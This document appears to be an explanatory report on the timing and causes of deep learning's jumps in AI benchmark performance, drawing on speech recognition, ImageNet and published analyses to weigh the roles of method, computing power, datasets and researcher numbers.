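Fields switched to deep learning at different times between about 2011 and 2020, with pretrained language systems arriving in 2018, so AI benchmarks in general did not change direction in any single year. Average progress across these fields would probably have sped up gradually as each one switched. The change was large in image recognition and modest in chess, where hand-written evaluation was already very good.

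### Why it happened when it did

The strongest evidence that the method itself mattered comes from speech recognition. A deep network trained on 309 hours of calls beat a Gaussian system trained on 2,000 hours, so the extra data did not make up for the older method. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, entrants using hand-designed features had the same training images as AlexNet but made far more errors.

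Depth explains only part of the improvement in speech recognition. In an earlier Microsoft experiment on spoken web searches, a deep network that identified only basic sounds had an error rate of 37.3%, slightly worse than the best Gaussian system's 36.2%. Gaussian systems already used finer states that depend on neighbouring sounds, and when the researchers had the network predict these states, its error rate fell to 30.1%.

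*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that neural networks could not have reached their current performance earlier, even with enough data, because computers were too slow. The history of the designs supports this. Xiong and colleagues point out that the basic network types in Microsoft's 2016 speech system had long been known. The Microsoft chapter suggests that other researchers may have tried similar ideas earlier but lacked the computing power and data to train large enough networks.

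Graphics processors were a convenient source of computing power but not the only one. Microsoft sped up its speech training 3.3 times by using four of them, while Google used clusters of ordinary processors. Computing power grew fairly smoothly, so it cannot explain a jump by itself. It may explain why any jump came around 2012, if large networks became practical to train around then.

Large labelled datasets mattered most in vision. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, recalled in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that before it "people did not believe in data". ImageNet was also useful beyond its own contest. PASCAL VOC had too few images to train R-CNN's large network from scratch, so the network was first trained on ImageNet. Adapting it to VOC then added eight points, which means ImageNet training alone had already produced useful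 features for detection.

More researchers probably helped later, but they cannot have caused the first jump. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), no entries in the ImageNet contest used deep learning in 2010 or 2011 and only one did in 2012, but nearly all did by 2014. The absence of earlier entries may make the jump look bigger than it was. If someone had entered a smaller deep network in 2010, the improvement might have been spread over several years.

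The method therefore best explains the jumps, and computing power best explains roughly when they happened. The steeper slopes that followed are harder to explain because datasets, computing power and the number of people working on deep learning all grew at the same time.

### What published analyses conclude

In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton dated the turning point for vision to 2012 and the one for speech to a few years earlier. He said the vision community's reversal happened "almost overnight", which describes how quickly researchers changed methods, not how quickly error rates fell.

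*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) dates the start of the deep learning era to 2010. It notes that before AlexNet, speech researchers had recognised the potential of deep learning and a deep network had beaten traditional methods in a traffic sign contest. Its findings about computing do not change if the era starts in 2012, so they do not help decide between the two dates.

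Constantin's 2017 survey found a break in some fields but not others, and the table fits that pattern better than it fits a general break. AI Impacts' analysis of AlexNet also counts against a very large jump, but it is weak evidence because it has only two earlier results.

Another doubt is whether ImageNet scores represent progress in vision at all. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines when gains on ImageNet are evidence of better image classification in general. It notes that researchers adopted techniques such as dropout because they improved ImageNet results, so some of the later gains could be specific to that test. Researchers at the contest's 2012 workshop had a similar debate about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to PASCAL VOC detection, and R-CNN showed that much of it did.

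Where the slope did change, the change may not have lasted. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, quotes the view that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". This was right about ImageNet, where error was falling about half as fast as before. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* also reports that progress continued to 2020 but more slowly. The view was premature for Switchboard, where error fell by 17% a year from 2015 to 2017 and the decline slowed to about 5% a year only after that. By then both tests were close to the limits set by ambiguous labels and imperfect transcripts, so the slowdown may partly reflect the tests.
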